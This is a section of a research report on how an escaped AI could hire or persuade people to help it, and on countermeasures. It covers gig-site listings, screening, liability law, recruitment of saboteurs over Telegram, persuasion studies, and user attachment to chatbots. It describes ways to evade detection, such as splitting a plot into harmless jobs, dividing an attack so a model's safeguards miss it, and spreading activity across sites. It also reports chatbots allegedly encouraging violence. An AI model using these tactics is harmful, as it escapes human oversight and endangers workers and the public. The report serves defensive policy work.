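Two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), made the first measurement of this market in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They downloaded the 303 listings that were public on RentAHuman on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through programming interfaces (47 by MCP and 52 with API keys). The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each.

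A listing posted through a programming interface may not come from an autonomous agent, because people can use these interfaces too. But some of the accounts behaved much like software. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, and used three names. Other listings included instructions to send results to an address that only a program on the client's computer could read. Agents can also use the ordinary website through a browser, so the number of automated listings may be higher than 99.

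Workers could not tell any of this from the site, which labelled 300 of the 303 clients as human, including all 99 that had used a programming interface.

Mehta and Deshkumar each read every listing separately and then compared notes. They sorted the listings they considered abusive into six kinds.

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts in bulk or for resale | 8 | $13 |
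| Posing as somebody else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering or checking information on the spot | 12 | $10 |
| Following and commenting on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Signing up to financial sites for referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

Some of these requests are bad by any standard. One client publicly offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, in effect renting people's identities, and 35 people applied. Another wanted somebody to pass as a different person in job interviews and daily meetings, a kind of help that North Korea's remote workers also seek.

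The largest category is much less alarming. Seven of its 12 listings were for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar also included among the security-relevant listings an agent's request for a drink to be delivered to a man in Barcelona at an exact time. The listing, quoted in Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), shows that the drink was a cold Pepsi for the agent's own user, David. An automated client that sends strangers to a particular person at a particular time is worth noticing, but counting this delivery as security-relevant overstates how much harm agents were trying to do.

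### Can simple rules screen the listings?

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to test whether the site could have caught the abuse automatically. The rules covered signs such as requests to create accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the site, and very low-paid jobs with many openings. Together, the rules flagged 52 listings. The researchers judged 51 of them abusive and one a false alarm.

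This result probably won't hold for new listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the 303 listings, then tested them on the same 303. They argue that labelling first prevented circularity. It did stop the rules from influencing the labels, but the rules could still fit those listings closely and do badly on next month's.

The six kinds of abuse also total only 35 listings, although the rules supposedly caught 51. Mehta and Deshkumar do not explain the other 16. If only those 35 were abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms, or about one in three.

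Keyword rules did much worse in a harder test. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied what evidence clients ask workers to provide. Automated rules first searched the listings for each kind of evidence, and human coders then read all the listings without seeing the rules' results. The coders found 241 listings that asked for proof of the worker's identity, of which the rules had identified 10.4%.

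The two results aren't directly comparable, because YeckehZaare looked for requests for evidence rather than for abuse. But requests for proof of identity are fairly concrete, and the keywords still missed nearly all of them. A language model that reads the whole listing would probably do better, though neither study tried one.

Rules of this kind are still worth having because they take almost no work to run. After the launch rush, clients were posting about 10 to 15 new listings a day. If the rules flagged the same share as in the test, staff would have to review two or three a day. Staff could even read every listing, though that would not work on a large freelance site, where abuse is an old problem. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research, done more than a decade before AI agents could hire anyone, which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as opening accounts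 or solving CAPTCHAs.

### How many agents are really hiring?

RentAHuman has attracted far more workers than jobs. In its first days the site showed more than 160,000 people for hire and 81 agents, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. Workers then filled the job board with advertisements for themselves. Wilkins' *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work* describes listings from a Swiss architect and from someone who wrote only "I do anything". Rogers tried the site himself and earned nothing, as he describes in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

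The site's headline figures make demand look larger than it was. On the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the homepage gave the number of bounties as 12,049. There were only 303 listings, but they had exactly 12,049 places for workers in total, because one listing may offer to pay 500 people to follow an account. Clients had filled fewer than 3% of those places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker in any place. Tani told reporters in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, although the data leave out any listings that clients had deleted.

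YeckehZaare's data come from 31 May, after the novelty had worn off. Searches of RentAHuman and a rival called Human Pages returned 981 records, all but one of them from RentAHuman. YeckehZaare excluded advertisements and other records that were not tasks, which left 779 listings. Of these, 48.5% were for tasks in the physical world, and 30.9% included a request for proof of identity. Clients had already cancelled 404 of the 779, or 52%.

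The site labelled 71 of the 779 clients as agents or bots, and Human Pages supplied one more. These 72 listings came from 20 names. In February, the 99 listings from programming interfaces had come from 28 accounts. The two studies counted different things, but neither found more than a few dozen automated clients. The site's rivals also had few jobs. GoHireHumans, a third site, had none in May and four in August, when Human Pages had none open.

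Agents have hardly begun to hire people. This is mildly good news for defenders, because a rogue AI on RentAHuman would be one of only a few dozen automated clients. But it would still have plenty of workers to choose from, since the median listing in February drew 29 applications.

The high share of listings that ask for proof of identity is more worrying. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *acceptable use policy* forbids clients from collecting workers' personal details, even an email address. On RentAHuman, nearly a third of clients ask for proof of identity, so a client that wanted to misuse people's identities could ask for them openly without standing out.

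### Splitting a plan into innocent jobs

Screening, whether by rules or by people, checks one listing at a time. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives the example of someone who wants to track another person's movements and has an agent divide the work among strangers. One worker confirms when a certain person leaves a building in the morning, and another notes which car is outside a different address at night. Each reports one ordinary fact, and only the agent and whoever instructed it see the whole. A moderator can therefore approve every listing without knowing that the site is being used for stalking.

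The same method works on AI models. In 2025 Anthropic found that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* says they got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm and dividing the attack into tasks that seemed harmless. A courier who sees a single parcel can hardly be expected to recognise a pattern that a carefully trained model missed while carrying out one long operation.

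The jobs a rogue AI hires people to do might be legal even when taken together. For example, it is legal to rent a storage unit, sign for a delivery and plug in a computer. The AI's presence there may not be a crime by anyone either. A moderator looking for signs of crime would then find none, and would have to check who the client is instead.

### Who answers for the crime?

When a plot is divided among several people, criminal law normally holds the planner responsible. Under the English doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime counts as having committed it himself. In an old case that Krook retells, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife.

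This works because Saunders was a person. If the planner is an AI, the doctrine excuses the ignorant helper and assigns responsibility to the AI, which no court can try. Krook examines who would be liable in five scenarios under English law.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to crime while pursuing a legal goal | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
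| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A group of users instructs the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents direct other agents, which hire people | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook's analysis includes a fourth actor, the AI agent itself, which is never liable. This brings the total to 20 combinations of actor and scenario. By his count, liability is clear in one, depends on what somebody knew, intended or neglected in ten, and doesn't arise in the other nine.

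The count makes the gap look bigger than it is. Five of the nine combinations without liability are for the AI agent, which people wouldn't expect a court to imprison. Of the 15 combinations that involve people, four carry no liability. The count also doesn't measure how often each scenario would happen. The table is more useful for showing whom the police could pursue if a rogue AI hired someone. A rogue AI has no user, so its case looks most like the third row, where the police may have only the worker. Krook expects that they would then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible.

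He proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge, so that a court could convict them without proof of intent or carelessness. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and hold developers strictly liable when their systems cause large-scale harm. He rejects punishing AI agents because another copy can carry on under a new account.

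Punishing users does little about an AI that has no user. Krook's most promising suggestion for that case borrows from Britain's Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was not careless. Under a similar law, anyone who released an agent knowing that its kind was dangerous would be liable for the harm it did afterwards. Krook admits that a keeper might not know of the danger if the agent had never misbehaved before, though he thinks that in many cases the keeper may well know. Like strict liability for developers, such a law might make developers and users more careful before an escape, but neither would make it harder for an escaped AI to hire people.

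Strict liability would do that by frightening workers off, but it would fall hardest on people the AI had deceived. It seems unfair to tell a worker he should have known the risks of working for an AI when the site told him his client was human. A worker who could be convicted regardless of what he knew would also have less reason to go to the police. Krook's milder proposal, a duty to take reasonable care, is better. Under it, a worker who accepted a huge transfer of money from an unknown agent without asking questions would be negligent.

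Krook's table leaves out the hiring platform, which has a registered address, takes a cut of the pay and can see every job clients post through it. Platforms tend to disclaim responsibility for the work. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service*, for example, make the client responsible for determining the task and state that the company does not supervise or direct it. A law that made platforms responsible for clients they had not identified would put the duty to identify clients on the company best placed to do it.

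### Saboteurs hired over Telegram

People have already been hired remotely for illegal work on a large scale, without AI. In 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officials, many of them suspected spies. Recruiters who the governments say work for Russia then increasingly hired strangers through Telegram, a messaging app. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Recruiters found many of the attackers online, but not all.

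The work often began with trivial tasks. In Poland, recruits earned a few dollars for putting up leaflets, and then several hundred for hiding cameras along railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine. A court in Lublin convicted 14 members of that network in December 2023. The pay promised for arson was higher. Lithuanian prosecutors said a Ukrainian teenager who planted a firebomb in an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW.

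Some recruits hired others in turn. In March 2024, Dylan Earl, a young man from Leicestershire, got other men to set fire to a London warehouse that held goods bound for Ukraine. He had been talking on Telegram to an account linked to Russia's Wagner Group. Whoever ran the account then told him that they could not pay him because he had acted without approval. Police found the messages on his phone, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

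Organisers have also split plots among several people. In July 2024, four parcels containing firebombs were sent from Vilnius. Three caught fire at courier depots in Germany, Poland and Britain, and the fourth failed. Lithuanian prosecutors later named 15 suspects and said the suspects had handled different stages of the plot and kept in touch over Telegram.

The most brutal cases come from Ukraine, whose security service had reported some 700 arrests of recruits by mid-2025, about a quarter of them minors. In March 2025 a bomb exploded in Ivano-Frankivsk while two teenage boys were carrying it, killing one and maiming the other. The security service said their Russian handlers had set it off remotely.

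Platforms and governments have responded to some extent. In September 2024 Telegram announced that it would give the phone numbers and internet addresses of people who broke its rules to authorities with a valid legal request. Its policy had previously covered only terrorism suspects. Police forces have also begun to warn possible recruits and ask them to report approaches. Britain's National Security Act 2023, under which Earl pleaded guilty, makes it a crime to help a foreign intelligence service, even unknowingly, if the person ought to have realised it from other things they knew. Lawmakers could apply this test to people who work for a rogue AI, which would exempt those who had no reason to suspect they were doing so.

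These cases suggest that prevention is difficult. Recruiters with no office in Europe found people willing to burn down buildings for strangers who might never pay them, and the attacks kept increasing through 2024 even as arrests continued. An AI could presumably send the same kind of messages in greater numbers.

On the other hand, the police caught many of the recruits, who were amateurs and carried their instructions on their phones. But detectives could start from the place and time of a fire, a lead they wouldn't have if a helper had only plugged in a computer. Most recruits also knew the work was illegal, which must have led some of the people approached to refuse. A rogue AI that offered legal work would lose fewer applicants and leave the police less to find. Arrest rates for arsonists are therefore a poor guide to how often its helpers would get caught.

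### Checking the client

Hiring sites mostly check the identity of workers, but a rogue AI looking for human helpers would sign up as a client. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises researchers "bank-grade ID verification" of the people who take part in their studies, because researchers don't want to pay for answers written by software. Clients bring in the money, so sites have good commercial reasons to make joining easy for them. Human Pages, for example, activates agents automatically when they register.

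Sites will turn people away when they fear legal trouble. In the JURIST commentary, a lawyer describes trying to sign up for RentAHuman from Iran and being told during registration that bounties were not available in his country. He reasonably objects that the site considered only his nationality and cited no specific law. Still, his experience shows that even a young start-up can refuse a whole class of users at registration. Sites would probably respond similarly to a law requiring them to identify their clients, and they might overreach in similar ways.

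To identify a client, a hiring site would check the documents of the person or company that pays. If software does the hiring, the site would also ask for an agent credential that names the person or company the software acts for. Paying by card partly covers this, because a bank has at some point identified the cardholder. Sites that accept stablecoins need the check more, because a stablecoin wallet doesn't provide that identification.

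A rogue AI could still pass a hiring site's checks with a rented identity or a front company. Nobody has measured how often false clients get past these checks, and the results for firms that sell shell companies give little reason for confidence. But the checks would force the AI to recruit one person before it could openly recruit others. That person's name would be on every job the AI posted, so the police would know whom to question if a worker became suspicious.

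Telling workers what kind of client they have is even easier. The website and the programming interface use different kinds of login, so the site can distinguish listings posted through each. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing on every listing which one was used. By May some listings carried an agent or bot label, but YeckehZaare warns that users or the platform had supplied the labels and nobody had verified them.

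A label probably wouldn't deter many workers. They join RentAHuman hoping an AI will hire them, and they compete for very few jobs. The label's main value would be legal. Once a site has told a worker that his client is software with no named principal, he can't easily claim later that he thought he was working for a person. The label wouldn't identify an AI that used the website through a browser under a human name.

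### Linking jobs and holding the pay

The obvious way to detect a plan split across several jobs is to compare the jobs. This is fairly easy within one site, at least if the client keeps one account. Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles, and they could connect the three names used by the busiest MCP account because its account number stayed the same. A moderator who saw all of a client's jobs together might notice that three of them concerned the same person's car, front door and office. The Polish recruits' progress from leaflets to cameras would also be easier to notice in a list than in any single advertisement.

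An AI could defeat this by spreading its jobs over several sites, unless the sites share what they know. They could compare payment cards, wallet addresses or the verified names of clients. Personhood credentials would not help, because they are designed to make it impossible to match the same person across sites. Sites would therefore have to require clients to reveal more than workers do, which seems fair, since the client decides what the job is. Sharing would also expose honest companies' plans to their competitors, so an independent body might have to do the matching. No such arrangement exists for hiring sites, and nobody knows how many innocent clients it would flag. It could flag estate agents, for example, because many of them send different people to photograph the same street.

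Sharing among sites built for AI agents would add little at the moment, because RentAHuman has nearly all of that small market. The gap is in sharing between RentAHuman and ordinary freelance sites, which have most of the world's online jobs and where an AI can pose as a person.

RentAHuman's escrow is meant to assure the worker that the money exists and the client that the work will be done, but it doesn't address the problem of rogue AIs hiring people. It doesn't always protect workers either. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot. The client never accepted the application and never paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many clients get small jobs done free this way, which would explain why so many completed listings show no workers. A rogue AI could do the same, and payment controls wouldn't stop it because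 there would be no payment to block.

A delay before the job starts would be more useful than a delay in paying the worker afterwards. Once the job is done, the AI has its photograph or its working computer and has already paid, so holding back the money would hurt the worker rather than the AI. The site could instead require a new client to deposit the full amount and wait a few days while staff checked its identity, and it could forbid any work before the client had accepted the worker. An AI could wait out the delay, but it could not react quickly when a machine broke down, and the site could freeze the deposit if the check failed.

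These controls only work on the platform itself. In 18 of the 303 listings in February, the poster tried to move the conversation or payment elsewhere, such as to WhatsApp or Telegram. A site can ban this and remove the listings it finds, but it can't monitor what happens after two people exchange phone numbers. Stricter sites would also push a rogue AI to recruit through messaging apps from the start, which Russia's recruiters have shown is possible. There it couldn't offer escrow, so it would have to persuade strangers to trust that it would pay them.

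## Countering persuasion and getting recruits to report

Some of a rogue AI's helpers would work for free, so banks and hiring sites would have no payment to stop. These helpers might be persuaded by an argument, be attached to a chatbot, or believe that AI systems deserve freedom or power.

### Persuasion by argument

Researchers have measured the effect of argument far better than that of attachment or conviction. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One of the most persuasive models, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 points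 compared with a control group. Among participants from the first experiment who were contacted a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Models moved opinions by 8.3 points when the researchers simply told them to be persuasive, and by 10.6 when told to use facts and evidence. The researchers also trained a program to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, which raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. Personal information about the participant added less than a point. A rogue AI could therefore argue well without a very large model or personal information about each target. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

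AI is now more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI posing as a person on a messaging app would have to work within the same limits, because instant 300-word replies would give it away, but it could hold thousands of these slower conversations at once.

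### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models tried to get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Signing takes slightly more effort than moving a slider in a survey. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the study with the debaters, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

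In the petition study, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The study compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so it could have missed a modest link between the two. But the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and produced signatures mainly among existing supporters. A rogue AI would therefore probably recruit best among people already sympathetic to it.

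Signing a petition takes a minute and carries no danger, but someone who hides a rogue AI's machines might have to lie to his family for months and could lose his job or go to prison. None of these experiments tested anything like that. The researchers also paid their participants, whereas most people can ignore a stranger's message.

A rogue AI could succeed by persuading a much smaller share of people than a political campaign needs to, though. If it wrote to ten million people and one in 100,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 helpers, but it would also have left evidence with nearly ten million other people.

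### Attachment to GPT-4o

The best evidence about attachment comes from OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during those days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it, for example at work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

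The protests continued for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts made between August 2025 and March 2026. But OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it kept to the date. TechRadar quotes the company as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

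Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o organised the protests, and posting a hashtag is legal and takes little effort. Still, companies and governments might hesitate to switch off an AI that many people loved, even if few of them would break the law for it.

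### The belief that AI deserves freedom

Some users go further and work on an AI's behalf. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and elsewhere. Many belonged to people who believed they had "awakened" a conscious character, which she calls a "Spiral Persona", in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. These users posted manifestos the chatbot had written and shared prompts meant to produce similar characters for other people. They also saved files that would let a character continue on another company's model, and the idea of transferring it often seemed to come from the chatbot. Some campaigned for AI rights, and others published plans for a successor to human civilisation, which Lopez found very silly.

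Lopez's essay is one person's reading of accounts she sought out, so it cannot show how common this behaviour is. It also does not establish that the characters wanted anything, because a chatbot may produce such text by following its user's cues. The users preserved a description of a character, which is much easier to copy than a model's weights. Even so, they did unpaid work that they believed would help an AI survive.

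A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that these users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings. Another, on a related post, *Persona Parasitology*, opposed alignment research because it would make AI more "slavelike". Two comments are not evidence of a movement, but a person with such beliefs would have a moral reason to shelter an escaped AI and might accept the risk of prison to do so.

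### Chail and Gavalas

Two court cases concern men who set out to do something violent while talking to a chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. For three weeks he had been exchanging messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, the chatbot reassured him that he could.

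According to Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, Chail conceived the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow in November, before joining Replika on 2 December. By Christmas he was psychotic and believed that he and Sarai would be together after his death. One psychiatrist thought that his loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to have given. But the judge also accepted that Chail abandoned the plan because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. He received nine years' custody, to begin in hospital.

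The second case is a lawsuit, so this account relies on the family's allegations, not a court's findings. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. According to O'Brien (2026), the complaint says that Google's chatbot Gemini guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* adds that Gemini allegedly convinced him that it was conscious and in love with him, and that he had been chosen to free it. Court Watch reports that he went to find a truck supposedly carrying a robot. There was no truck, and Gemini allegedly told him to abort. He killed himself a few days later.

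If a court accepts this account, Gavalas's case will be much closer to recruitment than Chail's, because the chatbot would have supplied the mission as well as the encouragement. But neither man did anything an AI could use. Chail was psychotic, and the complaint describes Gavalas as increasingly delusional. People in that state can seriously endanger themselves and others, but they would be unreliable helpers for an AI that needed somebody to look after its servers for a year.

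### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. The argument moved their views by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between people who were told an AI wrote it, people who were told a human expert did, and people who saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. Earlier evidence was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites experiments in which people found the same argument less persuasive when they thought an AI had written it.

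Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether labeling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive, just before the EU's disclosure rule for chatbots took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. At least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI, even without the label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

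People can disclose an AI's purpose only if they know it, and a rogue AI would not volunteer it. A general warning doesn't require that knowledge. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warned participants' opinions changed about 48% less. Adding the direction in which the AI would argue made no significant difference. However, participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, so a poster campaign might do much less for someone an AI approaches six months later.

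Psychologists use a form of advance warning called inoculation, which shows people a weak example of a manipulative technique so that they will recognise and resist it later. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos of this kind in one field experiment. Inoculation can therefore reach many people, but the results against AI are less encouraging.

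In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave 150 people tasks such as planning a trip with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Briefing people about its tricks in advance had no significant effect, but with only about 30 people in each of the five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Short alerts, which a second AI showed as soon as it detected a trick, cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When the alert also required a written response, the reduction was smaller and not significant.

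A larger trial of live alerts found a stronger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Those whose interface named the chatbot's manipulative tactics as they appeared shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that goal. Knowing about a hidden motive does not always help this much. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI steered customers towards sponsored books. A "Sponsored" label and a briefing only slightly reduced the share who chose one, to 55.5%.

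Live alerts would be the most promising of these measures if they worked as well outside the laboratory as in it. They need access to the conversation, which raises a privacy problem. A phone maker could run the detector on the phone itself, but someone who thought the AI was a conscious friend he was protecting would probably turn it off.

### Limits on companion chatbots

Companies can also make their chatbots less likely to encourage strong attachment. Wu describes two such changes at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and in September it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model when a conversation became emotional. Neither change was a controlled trial, and nobody has measured whether such changes make people less willing to take risks for an AI.

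Sudden limits can upset the people they are meant to protect. Lai reports that when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users experienced the change as the death of their companion. In the GPT-4o protests, individual complaints turned into a campaign about users' rights, which Lai links to the loss of choice. A company that gives notice and helps people through the change might create fewer sympathisers for the next model it has to switch off.

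Rules for companion apps alone would miss much of the problem, because although Chail used such an app, GPT-4o and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots. A rogue AI would also ignore any rules limiting affection, so the rules would mainly reduce the number of people already used to believing a chatbot over their family.

### Answering one AI with another

AI can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by around 12 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was much weaker when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence. Presenting the exchange as a debate did not detectably reduce the effect. This is encouraging for people who want to correct falsehoods, but it also suggests that making people wary may not protect them from an opponent with plenty of facts.

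Rebuttal can work while a conspiracy theory is still new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that, in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about both events. One to two months later, effects on other conspiracy beliefs appeared in some analyses but not in others. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations left people no better at spotting falsehoods on their own, so they would need a new rebuttal for each new story.

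A rogue AI could use the same technique in reverse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at misleading people, but a rogue AI would have no reason to follow such an instruction. A later correction reversed the effect, which is a more useful finding for defenders. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise suggests that people can benefit from hearing two AIs argue opposite sides.

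In these experiments the person hears the other side, which would be hard to arrange in practice. The experiments also concern beliefs that evidence can address. Someone who thinks he is running errands for a charity can find out whether it exists. But Chail sometimes tested whether his beliefs about Sarai were real, and the judge thought there was force in a psychiatrist's view that he did not accept the results. A person who misses GPT-4o has not made a factual mistake that can be corrected.

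### Hotlines, rewards and amnesty

A helper who becomes uneasy needs somewhere to report. A local police officer might not know how to handle a report that a chatbot asked someone to rent a garage. A national hotline could employ people who know which exchange, cloud company or hiring site to call. It would also attract many false reports, including some from people who believe that ChatGPT has awakened, and a rogue AI could submit thousands more. Staff would have to start with details they could check, such as a machine, an address or a payment.

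Rewards would suit hired helpers best, since money would do little to move people who acted from love or principle. The United States has offered up to $5 million for information that disrupts North Korea's ways of raising money, including its use of remote workers. In Malaya, rewards worked better for ordinary guerrillas than for the party's leader, so a similar scheme might do best with modest payments for reporting a working server or an active account. It should pay only after investigators confirm the information, and should pay nothing to anyone who helped the AI in order to report that help.

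Amnesty matters more for people who have already done something illegal, because every week of silence adds to the charges they could face. An encouraging precedent is the US Justice Department's offer of immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. After the department made the offer more generous and predictable in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members know one another and fear that a rival will confess first. A rogue AI's helpers could feel less pressure to confess quickly, because they might not know whether any other helpers exist.

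Ukrainian law contains a closer model. A citizen who has accepted a task from a hostile state can escape liability for treason if he has done nothing to carry it out and reports it voluntarily. A scheme for AI helpers would have to be more generous, because many would realise what they were doing only after they had done it. It could cover people who rented a room or lent an account, and leave courts to decide about those who had hurt someone. It should also make clear that people who were deceived have committed no crime, where that is true. Krook's proposal to hold workers strictly liable would undercut that assurance.

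### When a helper has nothing to report

Many helpers would never report anything because they would not have noticed anything odd. To a courier, a box of computer parts is an ordinary delivery. He may also think his client is a person, because RentAHuman would have labelled it as one. Even if he knew the client was software, that would not be suspicious on a website built for AI agents. He has not broken a promise or hidden a crime, and a reward gives him no reason to come forward if he doesn't know he has useful information.

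Hiring sites could tell workers to look at what the job involves more than at the client's manner, because AI can write like anybody. Workers should be wary if a client they cannot identify asks them to sign a lease, open an account, host equipment at home or hide the arrangement from their landlord. Many honest clients also want someone to receive equipment, so the warning should ask workers to get the name of a responsible person or company before they agree, and to report any client who refuses. Judging by *AI Watchdog*, the warning would probably work better on the page where workers accept the job than in a training video months earlier, though no one has tested this on hiring sites.

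Once one person has reported a client and investigators have confirmed the suspicion, the site could also write to everyone who worked for the same account and ask what they did and where. The courier then learns that his delivery mattered, and he may remember the address investigators need. This works only for jobs arranged through the site, and only if the site has kept its records.

Willing helpers, by contrast, know what they are doing and do not want to report it, so somebody close to them would have to notice. Chail told his family he was going to begin training with the Royal Marines. He sent his sister and about thirty other people a video explaining himself only when he was already in the castle grounds, minutes before he met the police officer. The complaint in the Gavalas case alleges that Gemini told Jonathan his father was a foreign intelligence asset. If so, it turned him against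 one of the people most likely to get him help. A hotline for worried relatives would have to offer care as well as investigation, because few parents will call if the only result is their son's arrest.

### The objection that this is propaganda

Many people would distrust a government that tried to change what citizens think about AI. The government could start by warning them about fraud and end up treating everyone who argues for AI rights as a potential traitor. Officials would also have a reason to call an AI dangerous if it criticised them. A clumsy campaign could also help the rogue AI. Gemini allegedly told Jonathan Gavalas that federal agents were watching him, and an official message telling him to stop talking to Gemini might have seemed to confirm that.

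Research gives this objection some support. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed their chatbot's purpose, people thought worse of the campaign behind it and favoured harsher penalties for it. A government that secretly used persuasive chatbots could expect the same reaction if found out. It would also be tempted to use whatever persuaded people best. In experiments on political opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues, the more persuasive methods produced less accurate claims.

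The best reply is that a government can help people resist manipulation without telling them what to believe about AI. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested took no position on any political issue. It roughly halved the AI's influence and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that people became better at telling reliable from unreliable information without becoming more distrustful generally. These results concern trust in AI and in information, so they do not show that people would trust a government that issued the warnings.

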